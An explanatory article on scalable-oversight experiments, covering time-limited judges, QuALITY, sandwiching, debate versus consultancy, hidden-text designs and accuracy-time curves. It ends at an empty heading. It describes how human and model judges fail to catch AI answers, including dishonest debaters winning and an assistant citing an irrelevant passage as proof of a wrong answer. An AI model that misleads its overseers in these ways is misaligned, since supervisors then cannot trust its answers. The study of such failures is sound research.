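# Measuring human checking cost in time-limited oversight experiments

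## Why oversight studies put judges on a clock

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisor cannot reliably judge the output unaided. Researchers study it mainly through experiments. Typically, they show a person, the judge, a question with either an AI's answer or arguments for two rival answers, and ask which answer is right. The judge often has too little time to work out the answer alone. The researchers then compare the judge's decisions on hundreds of questions with answers they trust.

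A *verdict* is the final decision on one answer. If three people vote on whether a summary is accurate and two say yes, the verdict is "yes" and it took three judgments. The *gold label* is the trusted answer, which usually comes from people who worked without a time limit. For a question about a short story, it might be the option that most readers of the whole story chose.

### Who checks AI answers, and with what time

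People check AI answers for at least three purposes, and human time runs short in all of them.

The first reason is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the behaviour that earned good ratings, so raters' mistakes can end up in the model's behaviour. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) listed the expense of human time among the practical problems of their method. Their remedy was to train a second model to predict the human's ruling and use it for most cases. This saves human time, but the predictor can only be as good as the judgments it learned from. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the same dilemma, in which human labels are expensive and machine labels can be brittle.

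In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts ranked documents and other deliverables in their own field without knowing whether a person or a model had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

Checking time also matters in deployment, where someone has to decide whether to use what the AI produced. An AI can write a literature review or a data analysis in moments, but establishing that it is reliable may mean reading the sources or redoing the work (*Managing Verification Debt*, 2026). Software teams already face this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output of code changes with AI. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without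 comment. The company did not have to undo or repair changes more often than before, which is some reassurance, although those measures only capture faults that somebody noticed. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at another company. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, and those who used AI to help them review did not report less difficulty in keeping up.

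### Making judges weak on purpose

Irving and colleagues sorted tasks into three levels of difficulty for the supervisor. At the first, a person can demonstrate the task, such as labelling an image. At the second, the person cannot do the task but can recognise success. For example, few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one. At the third, the person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even after seeing it, because the flaw is too subtle or the behaviour too hard to follow.

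Scalable oversight concerns the third level, where nobody can tell which answers are right. An experimenter who studies that level directly therefore cannot score the judges.

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this, which she called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task at which the AI is better than one group of people and worse than another. The weaker group has to get good work out of the AI, and the stronger group supplies the standard. In one of her examples, people who cannot program try to train a coding model to the level it reaches under feedback from expert software engineers. Her other examples involve economics or physics questions and translation between French and English. In the discussion under the piece, she added that the experts, and any data from them, must stay out of the training process entirely, because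 otherwise the experiment would test the experts' help.

In the original proposal, Cotra wanted researchers to argue or show that the human work would not have to grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each answer took 10 or 100 times longer to evaluate.

One commenter on the post doubted that the problem would be easy to solve, since people have faced it for centuries. When a business owner who doesn't know the law depends on a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants, the contract is usually worse than the one a legally trained owner would get. Another commenter suggested that, to find people who cannot do a task, researchers could take people who can and give them too little time or withhold some of the relevant facts.

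In a time-limited design, each judge has a *time budget*, the most time they may spend on one judgment. A judge who has five minutes and answers after two still has a budget of five minutes. Time limits are convenient because the experimenter doesn't need rare specialists. Ordinary readers serve as the weak group when hurried and supply the gold label when given as long as they need, and the experimenter can make the handicap larger or smaller by changing the limit. However, hurried people may not make the same kinds of errors as people judging work beyond their ability, so researchers who use time limits are assuming some resemblance between the two.

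### Debate and consultancy

Researchers want to know what kind of help lets a judge decide well when the judge cannot check an answer alone. Two arrangements are common.

In *debate*, two parties argue for opposing answers and a judge decides who wins. Irving and colleagues gave the example of choosing a holiday, with one debater arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks, and they continue until the judge can rule. The judge follows only one line of argument out of the enormous number available, so beaches, temperatures and Hawaii never come up. The proposal's central claim is that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues said plainly that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

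In *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong, and the judge asks questions and then decides. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). It is closer than debate to ordinary chatbot use, where a person reviews one model's answer with nobody arguing the other side. Experimenters commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that judges did worse under this rule than with debate.

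*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with people who had no expertise in ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5, a strong model from late 2025, wrote the arguments, and judges chose between two statements before and after reading them. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate helped on this test, but 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

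### QuALITY, the dataset behind many of these studies

Much of the early evidence comes from *QuALITY*, a set of reading questions by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). They wanted questions that a person could answer only by understanding a long text, and their method of testing for this made the dataset useful for oversight research.

The texts average about 5,000 tokens (a token is roughly a word or a punctuation mark). Most are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, largely from the 1950s to the 1970s, and many of the rest are articles from the magazine *Slate*. Twenty-two hired writers, most with degrees or experience in literature or teaching, read the texts and wrote questions with four answer options each. Each text had two writers, who wrote ten questions apiece. Writers earned a bonus for each question that careful readers could answer but hurried readers could not.

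To find out which questions those were, the researchers ran two checks.

In *speed validation*, five annotators answered each question under a time limit. Each annotator first read the question and options, without the text and with no time limit. Pressing a button revealed the text for 40 seconds, enough to skim or to search for a keyword. The text then disappeared and the annotator had 5 more seconds to choose an answer, with a blank counted as wrong.

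In *untimed validation*, three to five annotators read the whole text, answered all twenty questions about it, and marked whether each question was clear and answerable. The gold label is the majority vote of these annotators and the question's writer. The researchers threw out questions that had no majority answer or that most annotators found ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of 7,620, at a cost of about $9 a question. Almost exactly half of these are in the HARD subset, which contains the questions that most of their timed annotators got wrong.

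The researchers then had three new readers answer each of 367 sampled questions with no time limit. The majority vote matched the gold label 93.5% of the time (89.1% on HARD questions and 97.0% on the others). Timed annotators had been right 48.2% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The untimed figure comes from votes of three and the timed figure from individual answers, but pooling probably explains little of the gap. Individual untimed annotators agreed with the gold label 91.2% of the time, though their own votes had helped to set it.

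QuALITY provides both the weaker and the stronger human group that a sandwiching experiment needs, because the same kind of crowdworker is unreliable with 45 seconds and reliable with an hour. In 2021, the best model the researchers tried scored 55.4%, between the two groups. Models have improved enormously since then, so an experimenter who uses the dataset today has to check that untimed readers still outperform them.

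The HARD label also depends on who the skimmers were and how much time they had. A question that most of five skimmers got wrong in 45 seconds may be easy for someone with five minutes. The skimmers' accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, and the researchers guess that they learned better ways of searching.

The popularity of the QuALITY dataset is a problem for the field. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues observed that a leading study of debate between language models had relied mainly on QuALITY. They reached different conclusions when they ran a wider range of tasks.

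### One judgment, from the judge's seat

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) combined QuALITY with a simple form of debate. One of its questions asks what showed the humbleness of Si Pond, a space pilot about to retire.

The judge, a worker on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, reads the question and two options with no clock running. Either it was Si's failure to realise that he would be a celebrity at a bar called the Kudos Room, or it was his quaint behaviour at the banquet where he received a gold watch. The judge starts the timer. The whole story appears, and with it a short argument for each option and a few quotations in support. One argument has Si awed by the bar and playing down his fame when a woman recognises him. The other says that he cares nothing for gold watches and wants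 only enough money to live on. Both describe a modest man, so the judge has to work out which one answers the question. Clicking on a quotation scrolls the story to that passage. After 90 seconds the timer runs out, and the judge has 30 seconds to settle on an answer before the page submits itself. The screen then shows whether the answer was right. (It was the Kudos Room.)

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) estimates that the story would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and gave its own judges five minutes. Even the debate material could take longer to read than the 90 seconds allowed. Two arguments of up to 500 characters, each with up to three quotations of up to 250 characters, can total about 400 words, which take between one and two and a half minutes to read at the same speeds. The median judge answered 57 seconds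 after starting the timer.

Judges did best when they had the story and the quotations, and adding the arguments did not help. The one-minute limit may explain this as much as any weakness of debate, although judges in a pilot did no better with two minutes. Three workers judged each question, so a majority verdict on Si Pond took three timed judgments.

### What an experimenter has to report

Studies like this need to report the time budget, the human time spent on each verdict, and two error rates. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers that judges approve, and the false-reject rate is the share of right answers that they reject. In a two-option task like the one about Si Pond, the two rates are equal because every mistake approves a wrong answer and rejects a right one. They can differ when a judge has a single answer to accept or reject, as a code reviewer does.

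Suppose three teams each check the same 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. The figures are invented.

| How the team works | Wrong answers approved | Right answers turned down | Accuracy | Human time per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 80% | almost none |
| One judge, 90 seconds | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 80% | 1.5 minutes |
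| Three judges vote, 5 minutes each | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 80% | 15 minutes |

If a paper reported only accuracy, the three teams would look equal, and readers could not tell that the first team had done no checking. They also could not tell how much a longer time budget would have helped the second team, though the QuALITY figures suggest it might have helped a great deal. If the wrong answers were security holes in a bank's software, the first team would let through all twenty, while the third would let through four after 25 hours of work.

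## Making the judge weak: time limits or hidden information

Researchers make judges weak by capping their time, hiding the source text, recruiting people who lack the expertise, or replacing the person with a language model weaker than the one it supervises. Each method leaves the judge with different abilities, so a result from one may not hold with another.

### Four handicaps

A judge with a time limit can see everything, and would usually find the right answer given an hour. The judge can therefore check any claim the AI makes, and the difficulty is choosing which ones. Paid raters and code reviewers with a long queue are in much the same position. A time limit also spares the experimenter the search for specialists and caps the length of each session, which keeps costs predictable.

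In a *hidden-information design*, the judge never sees some material that the AI has, usually the story or article that the question is about. The judge can compare arguments and notice contradictions but cannot look anything up, like someone relying on an AI that has read a company's entire archive. The experimenter has to give the judge a way to tell real evidence from invented evidence. Judging one question about a story also reveals part of the plot, so researchers usually don't give the same judge a second question about it, and the material runs out quickly.

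Non-experts with no time limit can see the whole question but lack the background to answer it, though many could acquire it with textbooks and enough months of study. Using them as judges comes closer to what worries people about advanced AI, where supervisors can see the work but don't have the training to judge it. It costs more because experts have to supply the gold labels. Researchers often avoid that expense by using exam questions with an answer key, which limits them to the kinds of problem that appear in exams. They also have to keep the judges off the web and find out how much each one already knows.

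A weaker model used as the judge can read everything in seconds and still get the answer wrong. Researchers can run it thousands of times. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* covered nine tasks with about five million model calls and no human judges. This setup directly imitates a small, trusted model monitoring a larger one. It is less certain as a substitute for a person, because models and people may make different mistakes, and a model's running time doesn't show how many minutes a person would need.

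### A time gap and a knowledge gap in one study

Bowman and colleagues tried two of these handicaps with the same AI assistant. For the time gap, they used QuALITY with five minutes per question. For the knowledge gap, they used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions taken largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams, and set no time limit. Both tasks offer four options per question, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

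They simplified Cotra's sandwiching proposal by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys instead of a panel of experts.

The labelling company Surge AI recruited ten people, five for each task, and paid them at least $20 an hour with no bonus for accuracy. Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant, then a different 100 with neither the assistant nor web search. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model trained on human feedback to be helpful.

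The screen showed a chat window and the question, and participants had to ask the model the question themselves. A reset button cleared the model's memory of the conversation, so participants could ask again and see whether the answer changed. In the reading task, the story appeared at the top of the chat. The instructions told participants not to read it from start to finish and warned that the assistant alone would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right. After five minutes, the page submitted whatever answer the participant had selected.

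Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor would not. Bowman and colleagues accepted this because they wanted people to learn which strategies worked. Since everyone did the assisted questions first, any learning would have raised the unassisted scores and made the assistant look less useful than it was.

| Who answered | MMLU, no clock | QuALITY, 5 minutes for people |
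|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Participants alone, pooled vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, pooled vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The pooled vote gave more weight to participants' confident answers. The best prompting method had the model reason through each question 20 times and kept the reasoning that a second model rated highest. The 90% for MMLU is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score, while the 93.5% for QuALITY comes from real readers.

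On both tasks, individuals with the assistant beat the best model score by about 10 points but fell well short of the experts. Based on these results, it seems to make little difference whether judges lack time or knowledge.

The pooled votes suggest otherwise. Without the assistant, pooling added almost 9 points on MMLU and hardly anything on QuALITY. One explanation is that non-experts know different things, so their votes complement one another, while four people who all failed to find the right page have little to combine. With the assistant, pooling added 9 points on QuALITY but under 3 on MMLU. Perhaps the assistant misled several non-experts with the same false claim, while hurried readers went wrong in different places. With four people and 100 questions per condition, these explanations are only conjectures.

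Participants also worked differently on the two tasks. On MMLU, where they lacked expertise, they averaged 10.9 turns of conversation and two resets per question, and some asked about each option separately as a true-or-false question, resetting in between. On QuALITY they averaged 6.3 turns and almost never reset, probably because of the time limit. They checked the assistant against the story by asking for a quotation and looking for that quotation in the text, or by searching for an unusual term the assistant had mentioned, such as "radium gun".

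The assistant raised people's average confidence on QuALITY from 38% to 75%, close to their accuracy of about 77%. On MMLU it raised their confidence from 54% to 80%, somewhat above their accuracy of 75%. Pooled votes that reached the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 88% of the time on QuALITY and 81% on MMLU.

### The two participants who were too good

The human figures in the table come from eight participants, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group. Without assistance, one of the two had scored 84% on MMLU, while the other four in that group averaged 57%. The second had scored 89% on QuALITY, against 49% for the others. Both had beaten the model's best score. Sandwiching requires judges who lack something the model can provide, which apparently wasn't true of these two. The researchers could not rule out cheating, but based on their other contact with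 the two, they believed that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

The speed-reader's score shows a problem with describing a judge's weakness in minutes, since judges differ a great deal in how much they take in over the same time. Finishing a 5,000-word story in five minutes means reading 1,000 words a minute, three to six times the usual speed. The speed-reader may not have read every word, but 89% is close to the 91% that individual readers achieved with no time limit when Pang and colleagues built the dataset. The five-minute limit hardly handicapped this judge, but it brought accuracy below half for four others.

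A time limit alone doesn't show how weak the judges are, so an experimenter has to measure how well they answer without help under the same limit. The experimenter can then describe the handicap as "five minutes, at which these judges score 49% unaided." That score can rise as judges get better at skimming, as QuALITY's timed annotators did.

Adding the speed-reader back would raise the average unassisted score on QuALITY from 48.6% to about 57%, and adding the trivia expert back would raise the MMLU average from 57.2% to about 63%. The benefit of the assistant would probably shrink, since a person who already scores 89% has little to gain. Bowman and colleagues called the selection effect of these exclusions real but unavoidable, and noted that removing strong participants makes it harder to see cases where assistance fails to help.

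Bowman and colleagues excluded people based on the same unassisted scores they then used as the baseline, so the baseline could be low partly because they picked people who happened to do badly. This hardly matters here, because a 40-point gap over 100 questions is far too large to be luck, but it would matter with a gap of 10 or 15 points. An experimenter can avoid this part of the effect by selecting people beforehand on a separate set of timed questions, with a cut-off fixed in advance, and never using those questions again.

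The trivia expert shows that recruiting people without expertise has the same weakness, since people who look like laypeople on a recruitment form may know a lot.

### Hiding the story

Fast readers gain no advantage from their speed if the source text is hidden from judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) hid the story from the judges and gave it to the AI models debating it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had used the same approach with human debaters.

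The experiment used QuALITY questions about science fiction stories that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly but fewer than half of the time-limited readers had. It kept two of the four options, the right answer and the wrong answer that annotators had found most tempting. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model in late 2023, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, with the usual even split between right and wrong answers. Debaters had at most 150 words per argument and consultants had 300. This limited every transcript to 900 words, so that debate could not do better simply by giving the judge more to read.

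Debaters could quote from the story. A program checked whether the quoted words appeared there exactly, apart from punctuation and capitalization. The judge saw matching quotations in green and the rest in yellow, and was told to trust only the green ones.

The researchers recruited 30 people through the annotation company Pareto and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week the judges practised on 24 easy questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answers. In the second they answered 24 hard questions without seeing the answers. The researchers then kept 21 people, based on how much they agreed with the other judges and how well they explained their decisions. They ignored accuracy because someone overseeing an AI on questions with no known answers couldn't select judges that way. They later found that accuracy would have ranked people in much the same order. In the main test each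 judge answered 47 questions over four weeks with no feedback, for a total of 953 judgments.

| Help the judge received | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (question and two options only) | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy here. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear when judges read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and borderline when they could question the models after each round (p = 0.048). Debate judges who could ask questions were no more accurate than those who only read.

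Khan and colleagues measured the 60% in a separate experiment with 24 different questions, because judges could not see the same question twice. Differences in question difficulty may therefore explain some of the 28-point gap between it and debate. The comparison between debate and consultancy doesn't have this problem, because both used the same 47 questions. Khan and colleagues also didn't test people who had read the stories. They used the 89% that QuALITY's own unhurried annotators scored on hard questions, and expected the true ceiling on their more carefully filtered questions to be higher. So debate's 88% does not show that debate is as good as reading the story.

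Hiding the text also made the study expensive. No judge could see two questions about the same story, so Khan and colleagues had only 200 usable questions for all their human experiments. Judging took over a thousand hours, or more than $35,000 at the hourly rate. Bowman and colleagues' timed reading task took at most 83 hours (five people, 200 questions, five minutes each), or about $1,700 at the minimum rate. Most of the difference is due to scale, because Khan and colleagues collected over six times as many judgments.

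The model judges had biases that the people mostly lacked. They favoured longer arguments, and some changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. They were overconfident, whereas people judging debates were somewhat underconfident. With the first version of their instructions, they gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones. A researcher who tests a design on models before paying human judges would have to correct for these biases and still run the human study.

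### How much depends on the quotations

When a judge cannot see the story, verified quotations are the only part of the transcript that a debater cannot make up. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey partway through the study, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues also read every case that a human judge got wrong. In 67% of the debates judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. In 74% of the consultancies judged wrongly, the judge had failed to get the decisive passage out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer.

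They tested the dependence directly with model judges. Accuracy was highest when the judge saw only quotations, lower when it saw quotations and arguments, and lowest when it saw only arguments, since a model defending a wrong answer could then lie more easily. This fits what Parrish and colleagues found with hurried human judges.

Khan and colleagues said that their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence. Without the checker, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. They expected debates in other fields to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. A stronger model may also know things from its training that it cannot trace to any citable source.

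The checker confirms only that the quoted words appear in the story, so it can pass a real quotation that is irrelevant. In one conversation from the study by Bowman and colleagues, a participant asked what a space patrolman called Dennis had lost by spending a night in a pleasure palace, and wanted the passage that gave the answer. The assistant replied that the visit had let a pirate escape and offered as proof a paragraph about Dennis rereading a letter from a woman called Marla. The paragraph doesn't mention a pirate. A checker that looks for matching words would pass it if the assistant had copied it accurately. The participant could notice that it didn't support the answer and could also search for the pirate's name, because the story was in the window.

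### The case for each design

The main argument for a time limit is that the judge can still look up any claim and decide which ones are worth checking. Human raters make that decision all day, so a study of how much human time oversight needs has to let people make it. If the experimenter hides the source, the judge spends the minutes reading arguments instead, and the recorded time no longer measures checking.

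However, a judge who has the source may not need the AI. Khan and colleagues hid the text partly for this reason. When the judge and debaters have the same information, the judge can ignore the transcript and work out the answer alone, in which case the experiment measures the judge's own ability. A time-limited judge can do this by skimming, which some people do very well. If the text is hidden, the judge has to rely on what the AI presents, so any improvement over the no-help score must come from the transcript.

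Experimenters choose to hide the text from the judge, and lifting that restriction may help more than any debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested three tasks in which the debaters had an article and the judge did not. Debate beat answering without the article for every judge model except the weakest, but all of the judge models did best when they received the article. The paper describes the restriction as artificial and argues that experiments should also cover gaps in reasoning and knowledge.

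Hiding a 7,000-token story from a judge can reasonably stand for a much larger problem, such as a supervisor who has ten thousand documents and can't read them all. But that supervisor could still open a few of the documents, while a judge in a hidden-text study can't open any.

On balance, a time limit suits studies of checking cost, and hidden text suits studies of whether a format such as debate can help someone with no other source find the truth. Scores from the two are hard to compare. Timed readers scored 48.6% with four options, about 31% of the way from guessing to perfect, while Khan's unaided judges scored 60% with two options, 20% of the way. That suggests that hiding the story handicaps people more than a five-minute limit does, although the questions were different.

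### Letting the judge check a little

An experimenter can give the judge partial access to the text in many ways, such as letting the judge open a certain number of pages or look up a fixed number of facts. A small experiment that one researcher posted on an online forum in 2026 suggests that accuracy may not rise steadily with access. All of its judges were language models, so it is evidence about people only by analogy.

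The researcher used a model to write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model, had the description and debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. The judge was either the same model or a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters. Neither judge had access to the description. Before deciding, a judge could check a set number of factual assertions with another model, the oracle, which had the description and replied that it supported, contradicted or did not address each assertion.

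| Look-ups allowed | Wrong side won, 70B judge | Wrong side won, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates only) | not tested |

Both judges did worse with a few look-ups than with none. The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without look-ups and wrongly with them, and found two causes. Sometimes the oracle rejected a statement by the honest debater that was true or nearly true. In one case the judge asked whether the text said a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not say whether it was disputed, and the oracle answered no. Such rejections explained about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes. In the other cases, the judge confirmed a true statement by the dishonest debater and gave that debater credit for it, although it was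 irrelevant to the question. This error accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes.

The oracle's errors are a fault in the experiment, and a better tool would remove many of them. Crediting a true but irrelevant claim is more worrying, because people might well do the same. Still, the evidence is thin. With no access to the text, the larger judge was wrong in only 1.9% of debates, which suggests that the dishonest debaters were not very persuasive and left almost no room for look-ups to help. For the smaller judge, the difference between no look-ups and one is about nine debates out of 318, and three debates on the same question are not independent. The perfect score with 20 look-ups comes from 39 debates.

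This doesn't show that supervisors do better with less information. But experiments that give judges partial access should include a group with no access and at least two levels of partial access, and should measure how often the look-up tool is wrong. With only one level, harm caused by the amount of checking would look like a failure of debate.

### Seeing everything and still not understanding

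A judge who is short of time or never sees the story would understand it if allowed to read it all. So neither a time limit nor a hidden text reproduces the judge at Irving and colleagues' third level, who has the complete answer and unlimited time and still cannot tell whether it is right.

Non-experts come closer, but many exam questions ask for facts that an assistant can supply in a sentence. One MMLU question described a deed that limited later buyers of farmland to single-family homes on plots of at least two acres, and asked what kind of legal provision this was. The participant asked the assistant to define each of the four options, saw that a negative covenant is a promise not to do something, and chose correctly. A few definitions were enough to answer this question, provided they were accurate, but they would be far less help to someone who could not follow a long proof.

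Using a weaker model as the judge tests the effect of missing ability, and the results are much less favourable to debate. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 models debate with Claude 2, a weaker model, as judge on MMLU and other tasks where the debaters and the judge had the same information. The judge did no better than when it answered directly. They suspected that it could not reason well enough to use the arguments, which was one reason they turned to hidden text. In the Google DeepMind team's broader comparison, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little as a judge on tasks with no hidden article (p = 0.037), but gave Gemini Pro 1.0 no statistically significant gain. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better without the debate.

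These tests used models from 2023 and 2024 that had no training as judges. On questions of fact or mathematics, the debater assigned the wrong answer often conceded, because its training had encouraged honesty and it had no ambiguous story to quote from. Stronger models might do better as both judges and debaters. Until somebody shows such an improvement with human judges, the 88% from hidden-text debate is evidence about people who lack a document, but only weak evidence about people who lack the knowledge or skill to judge the question.

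### Choosing a handicap

The choice depends mainly on what the experimenter wants to learn.

| Question for the experiment | Handicap | Check before starting | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much human time does it take to check this kind of answer? | Time limit, with all material visible | Each judge's unaided accuracy under the limit, on questions kept for screening; a much higher score for untimed judges | Whether hurried people make the same mistakes as people who cannot understand the work |
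| Can a format such as debate inform a judge who has no other source? | Hidden text, with verified quotations | Accuracy with neither text nor arguments, on the same pool of questions; a trial without the quotation checker | Whether the judge would do better just reading the source; what happens where software cannot verify evidence |
| Can laypeople supervise specialist work? | Non-experts, no clock | A knowledge test for every judge; specialists who clearly beat the AI; no web access | Whether judges could manage work that a few definitions cannot explain |
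| Does partial access to the source help? | Several levels of access, including none | The error rate of the look-up tool | Whether the best level would be the same for longer sources |
| Is a design worth running with people, or can a small model monitor a larger one? | Weaker model as judge | Its accuracy when it answers directly; its verdicts with the two answers swapped; a cap on argument length | How many minutes people would need, and which mistakes they would make |

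## Setting the time limit and measuring accuracy against time

An experimenter who limits judges' time has to choose how long to give them. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes for a reading question and Pang and colleagues allowed 45 seconds, but each result shows how people do only at that one limit. Someone paying for oversight also wants to know how accuracy changes with time, such as whether judges would catch many more errors in ten minutes than in five, or do nearly as well in two.

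The experimenter gives judges several time budgets on comparable questions, keeps everything else the same, and plots accuracy against the budget to get an *accuracy-time curve*. Psychologists have long drawn such curves, mostly for decisions that take a few seconds at most. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews their work and describes the link between speed and accuracy in insects, rodents and primates.

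### The shape of the curve

For a question with two options, a common formula is:

accuracy = 0.5 + (L − 0.5) × (1 − exp(−b(t − d))), for t greater than d

Here t is the time budget, and exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The 0.5 is the score from guessing, so a question with four options would have 0.25 in both places. The other three letters describe the judges and the task:

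- L is the ceiling, the accuracy that judges approach when they have plenty of time. It falls short of 1 if some questions are ambiguous, some gold labels are wrong, or some questions are beyond the judges however long they take.
- d is the delay at the start, while the judge is still getting oriented and can only guess. For budgets shorter than d, accuracy is 0.5.
- b is the rate of improvement after that. In every further minute, judges close the same fraction of the gap that remains between their accuracy and L.

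Hypothetical judges with L = 0.90, b = 0.5 per minute and d = 0.5 minutes would have one useful minute in a 1.5-minute budget. Since exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, they would close 39% of the 40-point gap between guessing and the ceiling, reaching about 66% accuracy.

| Time budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 minutes | 50% |
| 1 minute | 59% |
| 1.5 minutes | 66% |
| 3 minutes | 79% |
| 5 minutes | 86% |
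| 10 minutes | 90% |

Increasing the time per judgment from 1.5 to 3 minutes raises accuracy by 13 points. Increasing it from 3 to 10 minutes adds 11 more.

The formula might fit a reading task if the judge searches a story for the passage that settles the question and has the same chance of finding it in each minute until they do. Then 1 − exp(−b(t − d)) is the chance of having found it by time t. If judges who have found it are right with probability L and the rest guess, average accuracy follows the formula exactly. If judges read steadily from the first page, average accuracy would rise roughly linearly until the story ended. Experimenters should therefore show the measured averages next to the fitted curve, because the curve will look smooth even if the data do not.

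Psychologists use several versions of the curve. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* plots d′ ("d-prime") in place of accuracy. d′ measures how well a person tells two kinds of item apart, separately from any bias towards one answer, and it is 0 for someone who cannot tell them apart. It suits tasks in which the judge accepts or rejects a single answer. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* uses a two-option version with the ceiling fixed at 100%, so only the rate and the delay have to be estimated.

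Fixing the ceiling L at 100% is reasonable when anyone could get the answer right with slightly more time. It is a bad assumption for oversight, where even readers with unlimited time disagree with the gold label on some QuALITY questions. But estimating L from the data requires some long time budgets. Suppose the invented judges above had worked only at 1, 1.5 and 2 minutes, scoring 59%, 66% and 71%. A curve with L = 1.0, b = 0.354 and d = 0.45 gives the same three scores after rounding. At ten minutes, the original curve predicts 90% and this one predicts 98%, so supervisors on the original curve would miss about five times as many errors. The short-budget data could not show which curve is right.

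### Why the time judges choose to spend gives the wrong curve

Plotting accuracy against the time judges choose to take does not show how a time limit affects accuracy. This approach would take less work than imposing limits, and many datasets already contain the necessary timings.

People without a time limit tend to answer once they feel confident, as *Bayesian adaptive model estimation to solve the speed accuracy tradeoff problem* explains, so their data contain few answers given before that point. Differences in item difficulty can also hide the benefit of extra time. Suppose judges get easy items right 90% of the time after one minute and 95% after four, and hard items right 52% of the time after one minute and 65% after four. If they spend one minute on the easy items and four on the hard ones, accuracy will appear to fall from 90% to 65% as time increases.

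*Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a large set of image labels that people had produced without a time limit. For 2,425 participants, the average time was longer on images they got wrong than on images they got right, and for only 118 was it shorter. People looked longer at some images because those images were harder to recognise, so the pattern does not show that extra time reduces accuracy.

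Differences between people also distort the plot of accuracy against time. Slow readers and careful readers both take a long time, while people who click at random take very little. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) reports that unusually fast or slow workers were less accurate than the rest, and that the relation between time and quality varied by item.

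Lim and colleagues also tried to simulate a limit from the untimed data by counting every answer slower than some cut-off as wrong. They correctly presented this as a worst case, but the resulting curve can only rise as the cut-off gets longer, regardless of how accurate people really are. People who know about a limit also behave differently. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014) describes the theory that a person who wants to be paid for a right answer before a deadline should settle for less evidence as the deadline approaches. With a known limit, many of the slow answers in an untimed dataset would have been quicker and less certain, and some of those would have been right.

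The experimenter has to set the time budgets and assign them at random. The horizontal axis should show the budget, because it is randomly assigned, while the time a judge actually uses depends on the judge and the question. The results should report both the budget and the time used.

### Assigning the budgets

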